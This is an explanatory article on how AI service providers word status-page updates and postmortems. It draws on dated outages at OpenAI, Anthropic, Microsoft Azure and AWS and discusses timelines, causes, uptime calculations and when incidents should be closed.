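# Public incident reports for AI services: what status pages and postmortems should say about causes and prevention

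## What status pages and postmortems are for

A status page is a public web page where a provider shows whether each part of its online service is working and posts dated notices about current and past incidents. A postmortem is a fuller report that the provider publishes after an incident, once its engineers have had time to work out what went wrong. Providers use different names for postmortems. OpenAI calls them "write-ups", Microsoft calls them "post-incident reviews", and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, calls them "post-event summaries".

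Providers post live updates while an incident is still open, so they have to write them quickly and with little information. Google Cloud tells customers in *Lifecycle of an incident* that its first notice often names only the affected product, because it puts speed ahead of detail. A postmortem can wait for the investigation, but some providers first publish a preliminary report, an early postmortem that marks which findings may still change. Microsoft's *After an incident* describes a preliminary review for its largest incidents, generally within 72 hours, and a final one generally within 14 days.

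### Who reads them

When requests start failing, a developer whose product runs on someone else's AI model reads the status page to work out whether the fault is in their own code, which models are affected, and whether the problem will last long enough to justify switching to another provider. On 22 September 2026, the first notice on Anthropic's *Claude Status* page listed three models with elevated errors: Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Thirty-eight minutes later, Anthropic reported that Mythos and Fable were back to normal but Opus 5 was not. A developer using Opus 5 could then have switched to Fable without changing providers.

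A business that lost service may be owed money under a service-level agreement (SLA), a contract term that promises a level of availability and usually grants credits if the provider misses it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) covers Bedrock, the company's service for running AI models. AWS divides the month into five-minute intervals, calculates the share of the customer's requests that did not fail in each, and averages the results. An average below 99.9% earns a credit of 10% of the month's charges in that region, below 99% earns 25%, and below 95% earns all of it. In a 30-day month, about 43 minutes of total failure is enough for the first credit. The credit depends on the error rate, the share of requests that fail in a stated period, and AWS counts only requests that return error code 500 as failures. To claim it, the customer must submit request logs and the date,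 time and availability of every interval below 100%. The customer can use the incident times the provider publishes to find the failures in those logs.

The same business may have to explain the outage to its own customers and management, which Microsoft gives as a reason for issuing official incident reports.

Ordinary users mostly want to know whether to wait and whether they need to do anything afterwards. When OpenAI closed an incident on 3 September 2026, it warned that some people who control Codex, its coding agent, from a phone might need to pair the device again.

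Journalists use status pages as a record. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had outages that same morning, and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* has a timeline drawn from the three companies' notices. The notices did not establish whether the outages had a common cause. SpaceX said an outage at its Memphis data centre had hit xAI's Grok, and apologised to "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX. OpenAI told another outlet it had suffered a "routing error". Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that unless the cause is clearly established, businesses cannot judge how likely a repeat is or how far their suppliers depend on the same infrastructure.

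The last group of readers is engineers at other companies, who have no stake in the incident but read postmortems to find weaknesses their own systems might share. Microsoft's *Azure status overview* lists learning by "the industry at large" as one reason the company publishes reviews of its broadest failures.

### The parts of a status page

A status page divides the service into components, the parts that users depend on. OpenAI's *System status* page groups them under APIs (which other companies' programs use to reach the models), ChatGPT, Codex, and FedRAMP, named after the US government's security programme for cloud services. Each component's status is usually one of operational, degraded performance, partial outage, major outage or under maintenance. At GitHub, the code-hosting company, degraded performance means that the service runs but is slow or fails on a small percentage of requests.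 A partial outage means that a significant portion of it is unavailable or badly impaired for a meaningful number of users, and a major outage affects most or all users.

Many providers run their status pages on other companies' software. Anthropic's *Incident History* page, for example, runs on Atlassian's Statuspage. Statuspage labels each incident's severity as none, minor, major or critical, based on the components that staff attach to the incident. According to Atlassian's *Top-level status and incident impact calculations*, the label is "critical" if all of those components are in major outage and "major" if only some are. So if one component is in major outage, attaching a second that is only slow lowers the label from critical to major, even though more of the service is affected. Staff can also override the label.

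Atlassian's *What is Statuspage?* explains that the product does not itself monitor whether a service works, so a component stays green until a person or a connected monitoring tool changes its status.

The uptime percentage on many pages rests on the same statuses. Under the rule in Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components*, if a component spends M minutes in major outage and P minutes in partial outage during a period of T minutes, then

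uptime = 1 − (M + 0.3 × P) / T

Atlassian's uptime calculation counts a partial outage at 30% of its length and ignores degraded performance. GitHub uses the same weights. *Status Pages*, by the engineering team at incident.io, another maker of status-page software, describes a rule that counts partial outages in full. One hour of partial outage in 90 days gives 99.986% uptime under the first rule and 99.954% under the second, so two providers' figures are comparable only if they use the same rule. Atlassian also lets customers edit past downtime to correct mistakes, and recommends the uptime display as a "sales tool". OpenAI warns that its figures combine all models, subscription tiers and error types, so an individual customer's experience may differ.

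"Degraded performance" is different from degraded quality, a fault in which requests succeed but the model's answers are worse than they should be. The uptime formula doesn't count such a fault unless staff declare an outage.

Readers can subscribe to updates instead of watching the status page. Anthropic offers email, text message, Slack, Microsoft Teams, news feeds and webhooks (automatic messages to another program). It sends text messages only when it opens or resolves an incident, so anyone relying on them misses the updates in between. The large cloud companies also run personalised pages for customers who log in. Microsoft posts most of its notices there and keeps the public page for broad incidents and for cases where it cannot reach or identify the affected customers. Google Cloud tells customers to use its public page in a severe outage, because the login system for the personalised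 page may be down.

### The four states of an incident

Each live update has a label for the stage that the response has reached. Atlassian's *Create an incident* defines four:

- Investigating: staff see the symptoms but do not know the cause.
- Identified: they have found the cause and are working on a fix.
- Monitoring: they believe the fix has worked and are waiting for the symptoms to subside.
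- Resolved: they have eliminated the cause, and the service is back to full performance.

In practice, companies use these labels more loosely. During the September incident, Anthropic changed the label from "investigating" at 00:57 UTC to "identified" at 01:17, but in the second notice it said only that it had found the cause, without naming it. On 3 September, OpenAI skipped "identified", going from "investigating" to "monitoring" and then "resolved", and later added a label of its own, "write-up published".

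Unlike a fix, a mitigation may leave the underlying fault in place. It reduces or ends the harm to users, for example by adding servers for an overloaded product. Google Cloud calls an issue fixed only when it is confident that its changes will end the impact indefinitely.

### How a request reaches a model

Reports on AI outages are often about systems that users never see, and they are easier to follow if the reader knows roughly what happens after someone presses "send".

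The request first goes through a login check, where the provider confirms who sent it and what they may use. A failure here can lock people out before their request reaches a model. OpenAI traced a ChatGPT outage on 20 April 2026 to an overload in the service that authorises requests, and some users had to log in again.

Next, routing software decides which region and machines will handle the request, and other services look up the customer's account and settings. These steps depend on configuration files that must be compatible with the software reading them. OpenAI reported that a configuration update on 25 July 2026 introduced routing changes that were incompatible with the version of an internal service then in use. The service could no longer fetch essential user data, and logins and other requests failed across ChatGPT, the API and Codex.

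The request then goes to one of many model servers, machines with specialised chips that each run all or part of a copy of the model. The model operates within a harness, which consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider adds to each conversation), memory handling, tools such as web search, and default settings. Changes to the harness can alter what users get without producing errors. All of this runs over networks and data centres that may belong to other companies. Two days before the configuration failure, OpenAI had lost traffic into and out of one region because a supplier's maintenance system mistakenly removed network routes.

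An incident in Microsoft's Swedish data centres shows how faults at several of these steps can combine. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes almost six hours of failed and slow requests to its Azure OpenAI Service on 29 September 2026. At about 09:38 UTC, a busy time of day, engineers began updating an internal service. The update emptied the service's caches, which hold temporary copies of account information to reduce database lookups. Two defects in how the service read its caches made the problem worse. By 10:00 the backend service that supplies account information was receiving about 20 times its normal traffic, and its machines ran out of network connections. An automated health check then prolonged the outage. Copies of the backend service that could not reach the database failed the check and restarted automatically, which left fewer copies to handle the traffic and caused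 more of them to fail.

In this incident, the trigger, the event that started the failure, was the update. The contributing conditions, things already present that let the trigger do harm or let the failure spread, go unnoticed or last longer, included the cache defects and the health check. "Root cause" means the cause that a report treats as basic, and many specialists hold that a complex failure seldom has only one. Calling the update the root cause would leave out the health check, which Microsoft blames for most of the incident's length. Engineers mitigated the incident at 15:40 by changing the check so that it no longer needed the database. They traced the extra traffic to the update only at 16:30, after service had recovered. Microsoft then listed corrective actions, which are changes meant to prevent a repeat, catch it sooner or limit its harm. One was a limit on sudden surges in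 traffic.

### From dashboards to write-ups

AWS says it announced its public Service Health Dashboard on 17 April 2008. Barr wrote in *The Service Health Dashboard* that customers could see 35 days of history for each service and subscribe to a feed. AWS added a personalised version in December 2016.

On 28 February 2017, an outage of S3, the storage service on which many websites and other AWS products rely, also prevented AWS from showing on its public dashboard which services were affected. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an employee investigating a slow S3 billing process ran a command at 17:37 UTC to take a few servers out of use, but entered one input wrongly and removed far more capacity than intended. Two essential subsystems needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years, and S3 did not work normally again until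 21:54. The tool that staff used to edit the dashboard also depended on S3, so AWS could not change the status of any individual service until 19:37. Until then, it used Twitter and a text banner on the dashboard. Fortune (2017) quoted a dashboard message that said Amazon was "actively working on remediating the issue" but gave no estimate of when it would finish. AWS afterwards spread the editing tool across several regions.

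AWS promises a public summary only after failures with broad and significant impact, and it lists 18 summaries from April 2011 to October 2025. OpenAI now reports on much smaller events. In December 2024 it included a postmortem in a status entry, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (OpenAI, 2024). In June 2025 it closed another entry by promising a root-cause analysis within five business days, and later linked the write-up there (OpenAI, 2025). It also published a write-up of the July 2026 configuration failure, which caused two disruptions of only about 51 and 34 minutes. These write-ups now provide considerable evidence of what providers disclose.

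### What a full report should answer

The big providers' formats overlap a good deal. Google promises symptoms, impact, root cause, remediation and prevention; AWS promises the scope of impact, the contributing factors and the actions taken. OpenAI's July write-ups have headings for impact, root cause, resolution and prevention. Microsoft phrases its headings as questions and, alone among the four, has one for what customers can do. Put together with the needs of the readers above, they give seven questions:

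1. What happened? The answer should describe what users saw, such as failed logins or slow replies, as well as what broke inside.
2. To whom did it happen? Readers need the products, models and regions, and some idea of how many customers or requests.
3. For how long? A business claiming a credit needs start and end times, with the time zone. Microsoft adds a caution that its times cover the whole incident and may not match any one customer's experience.
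4. Why did it happen? This takes in the contributing conditions as well as the trigger.
5. Why did nobody catch it sooner? Tests may have missed the fault before release, or monitoring may have missed it afterwards. In the Swedish case, Microsoft admits that its existing metrics did not effectively show that connections had run out.
6. What has changed since? A finished repair is worth more to the reader than a planned one, so the provider should make clear which is which.
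7. What should the customer do? Sometimes the honest answer is nothing, and Microsoft gave that answer after a networking failure on 30 September 2026. After the Swedish outage it advised customers to have their programs wait longer between repeated attempts, since retries had added to the overload.

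## What to post while the incident is still running

When a provider opens an incident, its engineers usually know that requests are failing and roughly which products are affected, but they seldom know why. Users have to decide whether to wait, retry, switch to another model or look for a fault in their own code. A live update is useful if it helps with one of those decisions, even if it doesn't explain the cause.

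Anthropic's live updates of 29 September 2026 improved during the incident, so they are a good example to trace from the beginning. Errors began at 14:00 UTC in the Claude apps, Claude Code (the company's coding agent), Claude Cowork (its agent for office work) and some API requests.

### The first notice

Anthropic posted the first notice in *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) at 14:21. It named the apps and the two agents, and told users that they might see failed requests, have trouble loading or sending conversations, or be asked to sign in again, and that retrying might work. Its staff could know all of this from error rates and complaints, without knowing what had broken.

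The notice didn't include a start time, which Anthropic first gave at 15:00. Even an approximate time would have helped developers earlier. A developer whose program began failing at 14:02 can reasonably blame Claude, but if the failures began at 13:30, the developer should look for another cause.

Early lists of affected products are often too short. Anthropic added the API to its list at 14:28. On 3 September, it listed three models in its first post about an incident, and 24 minutes later it posted what it called an exhaustive list of seven, according to *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) by Pulsetic, a monitoring company that keeps copies of providers' status entries. For those 24 minutes, a developer using Claude Opus 4.6 had no official sign that the fault was Anthropic's. A provider can avoid this by saying that it is still checking its other models.

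Google Cloud accepts a first notice with little detail so that it can post sooner. Readers can work out how quickly a provider posted if it later states when the errors began. The start times below come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts, including OpenAI's statement to WIRED about the 3 September incident. Some of the notice times come from Pulsetic's copies, and the one for 23 July comes from BTW Media, a technology news site.

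| Incident (2026) | Errors began (UTC) | First notice (UTC) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 11 June | 16:42 | 16:54 | 12 min |
| OpenAI, 23 July | 14:44 | 15:36 | 52 min |
| OpenAI, 25 July | 08:59 | 09:17 | 18 min |
| OpenAI, 25 July, recurrence | 11:24 | 11:35 | 11 min |
| Claude, 24 August | 04:50 | 05:06 | 16 min |
| OpenAI, 3 September | 14:43 | 14:58 | 15 min |
| Claude, 22 September | 00:50 | 00:57 | 7 min |
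| Claude, 29 September | 14:00 | 14:21 | 21 min |

Seven of the eight delays fall between 7 and 21 minutes. This is not a random sample, and a start time that engineers work out afterwards may be earlier than the moment when enough requests failed to set off an alarm. Still, some of the delay is probably time spent deciding what to write, and a provider can shorten that with a template. On 29 September, a first notice along these lines would have been possible:

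> Since about 14:00 UTC, some users have been unable to load or send conversations in the web, desktop and mobile apps. Retrying may work. We do not know the cause yet, and we are checking whether the API has the same problem. We will post another update by 14:45 UTC.

### Later notices

At 14:41 Anthropic reported that it had applied a mitigation and error rates had dropped substantially, but some sign-in attempts and agent sessions were still failing. At 15:00 it said there were two problems. It had mitigated the original errors at 14:36, and existing conversations mostly worked again. A second fault was preventing many users from signing in, starting new chats, making purchases and uploading files. Anthropic asked signed-in users not to sign out and promised another update within 30 minutes.

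The request not to sign out was probably the most useful sentence in the entry. When an app has problems, people often try signing out and back in first, and anyone who did so would have locked themselves out of a service that mostly worked. Anthropic could have given the warning at 14:41, when it already knew sign-ins were failing.

In its next update, 11 minutes later, Anthropic wrote that most services had recovered as of 14:59, but that some messages sent between 14:00 and 14:59 might not have been saved. The exact window let users check their recent conversations while they still remembered what they had written. A warning about possible data loss is worth posting before engineers have confirmed the loss, because users can easily copy a long message before sending it but would have to rewrite it if it were lost.

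Neither warning reached everyone. Anthropic's text messages cover only the opening and closing of an incident, so people who relied on them never got the advice about signing out. Others may have learned it from the press, since *Is Claude down for you?* (Schenck, 2026) passed it on to Android Authority readers at 15:08. When a user's next click can make things worse, the provider should also put the warning inside the product.

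During Anthropic's incident of 24 August, each of the four notices before the closing one ended with a promise to update "as soon as possible" (*Elevated errors for multiple models*, 2026). Anthropic posted them at 05:06, 05:27, 06:42 and 07:47 UTC, so someone who read the second could not know that the next was 75 minutes away.

Frequent updates don't help much if the text stays the same. Anthropic's *Elevated errors in claude.ai, cowork, platform, claude code* (2026) records that on 3 March 2026, users waited 84 minutes for a second notice and then got three identical ones within four minutes, each saying the investigation was continuing. In one entry, OpenAI posted the same sentence about monitoring the recovery three times in a row. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) has five notices in 48 minutes, but readers learn almost nothing from them beyond the change of label.

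Providers should say when they will post the next update, but avoid promising a time for the repair, which they usually don't control. On 3 September, Duke University told staff and students in its *AI* notice (2026) that there was no estimated time to resolution, and people can plan around that. Thirty minutes is a sensible interval between updates for a broad outage. An hour may be enough for a long incident that affects few people, as long as the notice includes that interval. If nothing has changed by the next update, the provider can describe what its engineers have tried since the last one, or list the products they have checked and found to be working.

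Many people read these notices second-hand. During OpenAI's outage of 23 July, University of Colorado Boulder's *Service Restored* (2026) told users what errors to expect and suggested waiting a few minutes before trying again. A help desk can write such notices more accurately if the provider describes the symptoms in ordinary words. If the provider says only "elevated error rates", the help desk has to guess whether people will see an error message, a blank page or a login screen.

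### Announcing a cause

On 24 August Anthropic changed the label to "identified" at 05:27, 21 minutes after opening the entry, and wrote that it had found the cause and was working on a fix. It did not name the cause in that notice or any later one, including the closing notice at 08:30. It did the same on 3 and 22 September. In one August notice, posted at 06:42, Anthropic wrote that it was working on issues causing "elevated requests". This was probably a slip for "elevated errors on requests", but a reader could have taken it to mean that a surge in traffic was the cause.

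Even a rough description of the cause helps customers respond. If the fault is confined to one region, they can send requests to another. If one of the provider's suppliers has failed, they should check whether their backup AI provider depends on the same supplier. A provider may have good reasons to withhold details, but it can usually give a category, such as a configuration change, a shortage of capacity or a failure at another company.

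On 28 August Anthropic opened an incident entry by blaming an "upstream cloud provider" and warning that some agent sessions might fail to start or disconnect mid-task, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors on Claude Code and Claude Cowork* (2026). On 23 July OpenAI wrote that it was working on a mitigation with a "downstream infrastructure provider". Both phrases evidently refer to a supplier, and "one of our suppliers" would be clearer. BTW Media pointed out that OpenAI had not named the supplier or given the cause, the regions affected, the share of requests that failed or the number of customers affected. Even so, OpenAI's customers knew that changing their own settings was unlikely to help.

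An update can name the cause briefly. When Anthropic closed an incident on 11 March 2026, it explained in two sentences that its main application database had become very slow after routine maintenance, that the problem lasted from 14:17 to 17:11 UTC, and that API traffic through its developer platform was unaffected.

It is safer to write "we have found the cause" or "we do not know the cause yet" in the text of an update than to rely on the "identified" label, because companies do not always use that label to mean that they have found the cause. On 25 July, for example, OpenAI opened an entry with that label but wrote only that it had "identified that users are experiencing elevated errors", which is a symptom.

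Engineers often have a suspect before they have proof. In March 2026 OpenAI told users of Codex that it had found "a likely root cause", according to IsDown (2026), another service that copies status pages. "Likely" was an honest word, but OpenAI didn't say what the likely cause was, so the hedge told readers little. A better notice gives the observation, the action and what would settle the question:

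> Errors began within minutes of a configuration change. We are reversing the change and will confirm whether that stops them.

That notice is still true if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. It is best to leave the term "root cause" out of live updates, since it suggests that the investigation is over. In the Swedish outage described earlier, Microsoft's engineers restored service 50 minutes before they traced the extra traffic to their own update.

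Ruling out a cause is worthwhile when many readers will suspect it and act on that suspicion. People who think attackers have broken into a service may change passwords and revoke access keys, and companies may start their own security investigations. But a provider can rarely rule out an attack in the first hour. "We have found no sign of an attack so far" is accurate at that stage, and the provider can revise it later without retracting anything.

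Such a line might have helped during OpenAI's incident of 23 July. Service recovered at 18:16 UTC, but OpenAI reported that its supplier's automated defences against denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic meant to knock a service offline) then caused a second wave of disruption, which lasted until about 21:26. Anyone who heard that those defences were active could easily have concluded that OpenAI was under attack.

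### The outages of 3 September

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed within about an hour and a half of one another. The coincidence was bound to start rumours, and the companies' notices gave people almost nothing to check them against. Anthropic reported at 13:41 UTC that it had identified a cause, but did not name it. xAI wrote that Grok was having issues and that the company was working to restore service. OpenAI first wrote that it was "investigating the issue for the listed services".

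While the services were still down, 9to5Google noticed a rise in user reports about Microsoft Azure, which all three companies use, and suggested that the underlying problem "might have something to do with" Azure. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, cited that article and wrote that a suspected Azure fault appeared to be "at the heart of" the outages. The guess also appears in the OECD's database of AI incidents, where an AI-generated summary in *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026) describes the cause as unconfirmed but possibly linked to Azure and dates the outages to 3 June 2024.

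Microsoft, Amazon and Google reported no outages in their clouds that day. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were working normally and that any report to the contrary was wrong. Suppliers can rule themselves out this way, but only the AI companies could explain what had gone wrong on their own side. SpaceX disclosed the Memphis outage that afternoon. OpenAI described its "routing error" to WIRED, so at that point WIRED's readers knew more than customers watching the status page. Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED.

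The following week, a contributor to the Privacy Forum mailing list wrote that it was "almost like they really don't want us to know the facts". There is no evidence of concealment. Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, found no public sign of a single shared failure and considered two other explanations, that the outages were unrelated or that users and automatic retries moved from the failing services to the others and increased their load. Anthropic could have narrowed the possibilities at 13:41 with one sentence saying whether the fault was in its own software or in capacity it rents. That was the time to do it, because the Azure theory was published before the outages ended.

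Anthropic did better at saying which models were working. At 15:25 it told users that only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had problems, so people could go back to the others. But its last two notices, at 16:06 and 16:23, listed the same three models as its first notice and omitted Opus 4.8, so developers using that model could not tell whether the fix covered it.

Reports also disagree about when OpenAI's trouble started:

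- OpenAI told WIRED that the routing error began at about 14:43 UTC.
- Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) has the first notice at 14:58.
- Tauschek writes that OpenAI opened its incident at 14:43.
- tbreak (2026), a technology site in the United Arab Emirates, puts the start at 10:58 a.m. Pacific time, or 17:58 UTC, which is an hour after OpenAI had closed the entry.

It seems most likely that errors began at 14:43 and that OpenAI posted its first notice 15 minutes later. The time tbreak gave fits this timeline if it is Eastern time with the wrong label. Sources also disagree about when the incident ended. ITPro gives 16:15 UTC, while Pulsetic and Tauschek both give 16:55. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure but gives a start time for Claude that is seven minutes earlier.

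OpenAI put no times in the text of its notices. If a provider writes "errors began at 14:43 UTC", readers don't have to infer the start from the time of posting or work out the time zone. Stating the recovery time helps in the same way. OpenAI told WIRED that it had a solution in place by about 15:17, but it did not report a mitigation on its status page until 15:50.

### Recovery and closure

Once a mitigation takes effect, the provider can see that error rates have fallen but can't yet be sure they will stay down. It should post a recovery notice that lists what works again and what doesn't, and leave the incident entry open.

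OpenAI's disruptions on 25 July 2026 show how hard it is to judge when to close an incident. OpenAI's write-up (2026) describes two disruptions, from about 08:59 to 09:50 UTC and from about 11:24 to 11:58 UTC. Pulsetic's *Elevated error rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI marked the incident resolved at 11:08, between the two. Arkolith's *OpenAI Outage Puts Codex Reliability on Trial*, a news article based on OpenAI's official status history, lists two separate entries, one that ended at 11:08 and another that began at 11:35. Service had been back for 78 minutes when OpenAI closed the first entry, but the closure was premature because the fault could still return, as it did 16 minutes later.

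The trigger was a configuration update that was incompatible with an internal service. OpenAI's engineers ended the first disruption with a rollback, restoring the previous configuration. A rollback alone doesn't stop an automated deployment system from reinstalling the faulty version, so someone also has to block that version. A bug in OpenAI's deployment system kept the block from working properly, and nobody noticed. The next automated deployment reapplied the faulty configuration, and logins and other requests began to fail again. The engineers repeated the rollback, applied the correct block and later fixed the bug. OpenAI also plans to make sure that blocks apply to "the correct components", which suggests that the original block missed the part of the system it was meant to protect.

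Waiting longer to close the entry might not have helped. The errors returned 94 minutes after the rollback, so OpenAI could have closed it too soon even under a rule requiring 90 minutes of normal service. Google Cloud's stricter test, which requires confidence that the impact will not return, could also have failed because OpenAI's engineers did not know about the bug. It is safer to ask what could undo the mitigation and then test for it. The engineers could have paused automated deployments until they had confirmed on a single machine that the system would refuse the blocked configuration.

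OpenAI closed the second entry even faster. According to Pulsetic, it reported a mitigation at 11:46 and full recovery at 11:57, about a minute before the end time in the write-up. The write-up's times are approximate, so OpenAI may have reported recovery before or after the incident ended. Either way, it left almost no time to watch for a recurrence, although the fault had already come back once.

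Other incidents also support keeping entries open. On 7 July 2026, Anthropic saw success rates return to normal but kept its entry open because it wanted to prevent a recurrence. Errors came back, mainly on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reported normal rates "once again" at 23:19 UTC and closed the entry 27 minutes later (Anthropic, *Elevated errors for some models*, 2026). In a 2025 incident, Anthropic moved an open entry back from "monitoring" to "investigating" after 27 minutes, and the incident then went on for almost three and a half hours (Anthropic, *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4*, 2025). By contrast, OpenAI marked its Codex incident of 9 March 2026 resolved in the evening and had to reopen it the next morning after new complaints.

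If a fault returns after its incident entry is closed, reopening that entry is usually better than starting a new one. Anthropic's status page lets people subscribe to a single incident, and those subscribers would presumably miss a new entry about the same fault. A provider that does start a new entry should link the two, so that readers of the incident history don't mistake one long disruption for two short ones.

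Under Atlassian's definition, an incident is not "resolved" just because service is restored. If the cause remains, the provider should say so in the closing notice, for example by writing that service is normal but a permanent repair is still to come. The notice should also give the start and end of the impact in UTC, the affected products, any lost data and anything users still have to do. On 24 August Anthropic gave these times in both Pacific time and UTC, though it never named the cause. If a postmortem will follow, the notice should promise it, as OpenAI did in June 2025.

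The status page should also mention any compensation. After the July failures, Tibo Sottiaux of OpenAI announced on X that the company had reset usage limits for all users of Codex and ChatGPT Work, and called the event an almost global outage. Pulsetic lists both incidents as "minor", and neither closing notice mentions the reset.

### Should software post the updates?

A provider could let its monitoring software open incidents without waiting for a person. The main argument for this is speed, particularly at night. OpenAI's failure of 25 July began at 1:59 a.m. in California, and the company posted its first notice 18 minutes later. Automatic posting would also make it harder for a company to delay admitting a problem in the hope that it will pass.

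The main argument against it is the risk of false alarms, and outside trackers supply some examples. Pulsetic (2026) claims to have detected an incident on 11 June 1,300 minutes before Anthropic acknowledged it. But Anthropic dates the start of the errors to 12 minutes before its first notice, so whatever Pulsetic detected the previous day was almost certainly something else. Pulsetic also claims a lead of 140 minutes on the second OpenAI entry of 25 July. But its 09:15 alert belongs to the earlier disruption, which OpenAI acknowledged at 09:17, so the actual lead was two minutes.

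Google recorded no Gemini incident on 3 September, but Tauschek cites reports that user complaints and failures measured by third parties rose sharply for about half an hour. The University of Iowa also listed Gemini among the services that were down. Either Google left out a brief problem or the outside signals were misleading.

These cases are mostly a reason not to rely on user complaints and outside probes. A provider has much better data, because it can measure the share of real requests that fail. But its automation may depend on the system that has broken, as AWS's dashboard did in 2017.

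Software is also bad at producing the most useful parts of a live update. It can detect failed logins, but a person has to realise that users who are already signed in should not sign out. Services that automatically repeat a provider's notices can't add this kind of advice either. NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on September 29, 2026* (2026) explains that its software checks Anthropic's page every minute and sends out a plain-language version, but cannot detect an outage before Anthropic reports it. The page put the recovery that day at about 16:27 UTC but could not explain the cause, because Anthropic had not published a detailed explanation.

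Software can reasonably open the entry once the error rate has stayed above a set threshold for a few minutes, listing the product, the start time and the time of the next update. A person should write everything after that and decide when to close the entry. On 25 July, error rates were normal for more than an hour, so software that monitored only those rates would have closed the entry, as OpenAI did.

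## How the full report differs from live updates, and when it is due

Different people usually write the live updates and the postmortem. At Google Cloud, the Service Health team handles messages to customers during an incident while product engineers look for the cause. After every incident, the company holds an internal retrospective to review what went wrong and what to improve, but it publishes a report only when the impact was very wide and serious.

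| | Live update | Postmortem |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help users decide what to do now | Explain the failure and what the provider is changing |
| Certainty | Provisional, and some of it will turn out wrong | Findings the provider will stand behind, with open points marked |
| Detail | Symptoms, affected products, workarounds, time of the next update | Timeline, measured impact, causes, corrective actions |
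| Author | Staff on duty, often a communications team | The engineers who investigated, sometimes a senior executive |
| Review | A few minutes, by whoever is available | Usually days, after an internal retrospective |

The full report and the live updates can also give very different lengths for the same outage. OpenAI's write-up of an outage on 3 June 2026 says the disruption lasted two and a quarter hours, from 04:46 to 07:01 UTC. Pulsetic's *Elevated error rates on Codex, ChatGPT and Responses API* (2026) lists it as 6 hours 11 minutes, because Pulsetic counts from OpenAI's first notice to its closing one. OpenAI kept the entry open for about four hours after service returned to normal. That was a sensible precaution, but a customer who wants to know how long requests were failing needs the write-up.

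### OpenAI's outage of 10 June 2025

ChatGPT and OpenAI's API had problems for more than 15 hours on 10 June 2025. OpenAI posted 21 live updates, the last of which closed the entry. IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025) gives the times of the first 20. The table shows some of them beside the timeline from OpenAI's write-up, converted from Pacific time.

| Time (UTC) | What OpenAI told users at the time | What OpenAI wrote later |
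|---|---|---|
| 06:36 | Investigating an issue | Servers start losing their network connections, and alerts go off |
| 08:07 | Some users have errors and slow responses | |
| 08:45 | | About 5% of requests are failing |
| 09:00 | | Engineers start re-imaging servers, and the worst six hours begin |
| 09:26 | Still investigating | |
| 12:35 | Root cause identified, but not named | |
| 13:49 | | Engineers deploy automation to restart the remaining servers |
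| 14:54 | The API is recovering, and full recovery may take a few more hours | |
| 15:00 | | Systems are near full recovery |
| 17:20 | Mitigation applied | |
| 19:30 | | The API has fully recovered |
| 19:34 | The API has fully recovered | |
| 22:00 | | All services are fully restored |
| 22:32 | Voice mode still has errors | |

In the write-up, OpenAI traced the outage to a daily scheduled update of the operating system on the GPU servers that run its models. The update restarted systemd-networkd, a program that manages network connections. It conflicted with another networking tool on the same servers, and the conflict deleted the routes that tell each server where to send traffic. The affected servers dropped off the network, and the rest could not handle all the requests. At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests failed. Engineers recovered the servers by re-imaging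 them, or wiping the system software and installing a fresh copy. This took a long time because OpenAI had no emergency tool for restoring the network connections directly.

Users learned almost none of this during the outage. OpenAI labeled its first eight updates "investigating", keeping that label until after 12:03, and in most of them it repeated that some users had errors and slow responses. At 12:35 OpenAI wrote that it had identified the root cause and was working on a mitigation. It posted the same text at 13:07 and 13:43.

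"Investigating" may have accurately described OpenAI's search for the cause until 12:35, even though engineers started re-imaging servers at 09:00. Re-imaging is a general remedy, and an engineer can rebuild a server that has dropped off the network without knowing why it dropped off. The 09:00 start therefore doesn't show that OpenAI knew the cause three and a half hours before it said so.

But OpenAI could have described what it did know. By its own account, the first alerts went off because servers were losing their network connections, and by 09:00 it had chosen a remedy. The 09:26 update could have read:

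> Since 06:36 UTC, many of our servers have lost their network connections, so ChatGPT and the API are short of capacity. We are rebuilding those servers. We do not know yet why this happened or how long the work will take, but a quick recovery is unlikely. We will post the next update by 10:00 UTC.

A business that read this could have moved its traffic to another provider for the day instead of checking the page every half hour. Until 14:54, almost six hours after the re-imaging began, OpenAI gave no indication of how long the outage might last. At 12:35 it could also have said that a scheduled software update had caused the outage. Customers would then have known that the fault was not in their own code and that nobody had attacked OpenAI.

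Outsiders could work out some of this. Mike Hicks of ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, argued in *ITOps Lessons From Outages at Google Cloud and OpenAI* that a surge in traffic was an unlikely cause, because the outage began late on a Monday evening in California and lasted too long. ThousandEyes had also measured slow page loads without any change in network conditions, which pointed to a fault inside OpenAI's systems. Hicks had already seen OpenAI's explanation when he wrote this, so we can't tell what he would have guessed without it. This kind of evidence could not have led anyone to a conflict between two networking programs.

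The write-up is not always more accurate than the live updates. OpenAI's write-up gives 22:00 as the time all services were fully restored, but at 22:32 OpenAI had told users that voice mode still had errors. OpenAI also described its systems as near full recovery by 15:00, more than two hours before it reported applying the mitigation. The start time in the write-up, 06:36, is also odd because it is the same minute as OpenAI's first notice, and the company's first notices in 2026 came 11 to 52 minutes after the errors began. OpenAI may have copied one time from the other. Postmortem writers should compare their reports with the live updates and explain any differences.

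The write-up has no publication date, so readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI met the five-business-day deadline it had set in the closing notice. OpenAI had made the same promise, word for word, after an incident on 22 May 2025. About eight months later, its entry for that incident still showed the promise but no write-up.

### What providers promise and how long they take

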